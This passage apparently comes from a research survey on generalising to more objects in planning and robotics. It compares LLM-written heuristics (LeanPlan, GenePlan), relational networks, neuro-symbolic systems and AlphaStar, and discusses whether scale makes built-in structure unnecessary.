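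In one blocks-world case, b1 is on b2, b3 is on b4, and the goal is to swap b1 and b3. The first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gave an estimate of 4. The agent got stuck because picking up either block raised the estimate to 5. The heuristic counted the other block as an obstacle only after the pickup. The corrected heuristic checks for cycles of any length in which blocks obstruct each other, and adds 2 when it finds one. The initial estimate is now 6, and picking up a block lowers it to 5.

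The heuristics solved an average of 623 (69%) of the competition's 900 problems, most of which were much larger than those in training. The agent got stuck only once in 2,700 runs, and the other failures came from the five-minute time limit, so the rules worked very well on larger problems. The 69% success rate is close to the 74% for Aichmüller and colleagues' relational network, so a small network designed for relations can still compete with programs from a much larger model.

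Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, tackled the harder task of finding shortest plans. A standard search method guarantees a shortest plan if its heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote heuristics for 13 domains and proved that they have this property. For a lift, the heuristic is

estimate = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number riding, and F is the number of different floors the lift still has to visit. With three passengers waiting, one riding and five floors to visit, the estimate is 12. Boarding, leaving and moving to another floor each reduce it by at most 1, so the lift needs at least 12 more actions. The argument is the same for any number of passengers.

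Developing each heuristic and its proof took about 70 minutes and cost $17.30 on average. With these heuristics, LeanPlan solved 281 of the 900 competition problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner for shortest plans. Of the 595 problems with more objects than any training problem in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13. The proofs ensure that every plan LeanPlan finds is a shortest one, but LeanPlan can still run out of time before finding one.

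### What a network can learn without predicates

Choosing predicates takes work, and a poor choice can make a good policy impossible to express. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a robot that learns its own set of discrete states, then plans by searching a graph of the transitions between them. It completed a four-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 15 moves, by combining transitions from its training data. This shows generalisation to a longer sequence but not to more objects, since a fifth disk would create states the robot had never seen.

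Networks that aren't given relations can also need much more data. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), neural baselines failed at the Tower of Hanoi even after 500 full demonstrations, while a system that combined neural skills with symbolic planning learned from a handful of demonstrations. That system also used positions relative to the relevant objects, which the baselines lacked, so the two approaches didn't have the same information.

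Networks can also tolerate noise better than logical rules. If on(a,b) is true when the centres of two blocks are less than 2 cm apart horizontally, a measurement error of 2 mm can make the atom false and lead a rule to produce a completely different action. A network that receives the distance itself can adjust its action gradually. In Jiang and Luo's windy cliff task, however, the ordinary network outperformed the logical rules only on the grid used in training.

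Some useful properties have no predicate. A cube may be slippery, or a tower may lean slightly, and a policy that learns from images can respond to these properties if its training includes enough examples. This is a reason not to rely only on hand-written predicates, but relational networks don't have to, because an object's vector can describe how far it leans.

*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines learned perception with symbolic structure. It keeps the perception of a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, and adds a component that divides the instruction into steps and tracks which one the robot is carrying out. With few demonstrations, this raised success on a standard benchmark from 71.2% to 76.5%, and success with a real robot from 40% to 60%. These results don't measure how performance changes with more objects.

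A language model's clearest advantage over a specialised relational policy is that it works in many domains. Gemini solved problems in all eight of Corrêa and colleagues' domains with the same weights, whereas Müller and colleagues needed a separate policy for each domain. But classical planners also work in any domain, and they run on a single processor core with 8 GB of memory. DeepSeek-R1, another language model in the comparison, needs more than 1,000 GB of graphics memory.

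A language model can write one program to solve many problems in a domain, which spreads the model's cost over all of them. In *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026), programs written with GPT-4o cost an average of $1.82 per domain and solved each new problem in about half a second. They scored 0.91 on a measure of plan quality, compared with 0.93 for the best planners.

### AlphaStar as a mixed case

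In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II, above 99.8% of ranked human players. The game supplied a list of the visible units and their properties, and a transformer compared the units with one another, so the network could accept a changing number of them. But AlphaStar had to learn which relations between units mattered.

AlphaStar first learned from nearly a million human games, then from a huge number of games against other versions of itself. The number of units changes constantly within a game, so its training already covered the range it would meet later. AlphaStar is strong evidence that attention over a list of objects can work at scale, but it doesn't test zero-shot size generalisation.

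### Does scale make built-in structure unnecessary?

Rich Sutton made the best-known case for relying on scale in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that, throughout the history of AI, general methods that use more computation have eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Applied to relational problems, the argument is that built-in structure only makes up for a shortage of data and computation. On this view, a large enough network will learn the relations it needs, including ones no designer thought of, and won't be held back by a bias that doesn't fit the task.

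Planning results support this argument. On Corrêa and colleagues' 360 problems, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205, although none of these models had a component designed for blocks or packages. Dense image features also matched slots when there was enough varied data.

However, these language models are transformers, which have part of the relational bias, so their success isn't evidence that a flat network with a separate weight for every input would do as well. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's improvement mainly to training for reasoning, so size alone doesn't explain it.

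Explicit structure can still help large models. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model identifies the facts relevant to a household task, and a symbolic planner then finds the actions. The system succeeded in 94.5–99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3–97.8% in another, depending on the model. A small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger model choosing actions itself. But part of this advantage came from better information, because the planner had an exact description of what each action does.

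Scale also helps less where data are slow to collect. Text about planning is plentiful, but practising with thirty real cubes takes a long time, and a robot that already treats all cubes alike needs less practice.

These studies don't yet show whether newer models can handle more objects. Corrêa and colleagues compare generations of models by their total scores, and Bohnet and colleagues increase the number of blocks but test only Gemini 3 Pro. A direct test would give successive models the same reasoning budget and measure the number of objects at which each starts to fail.
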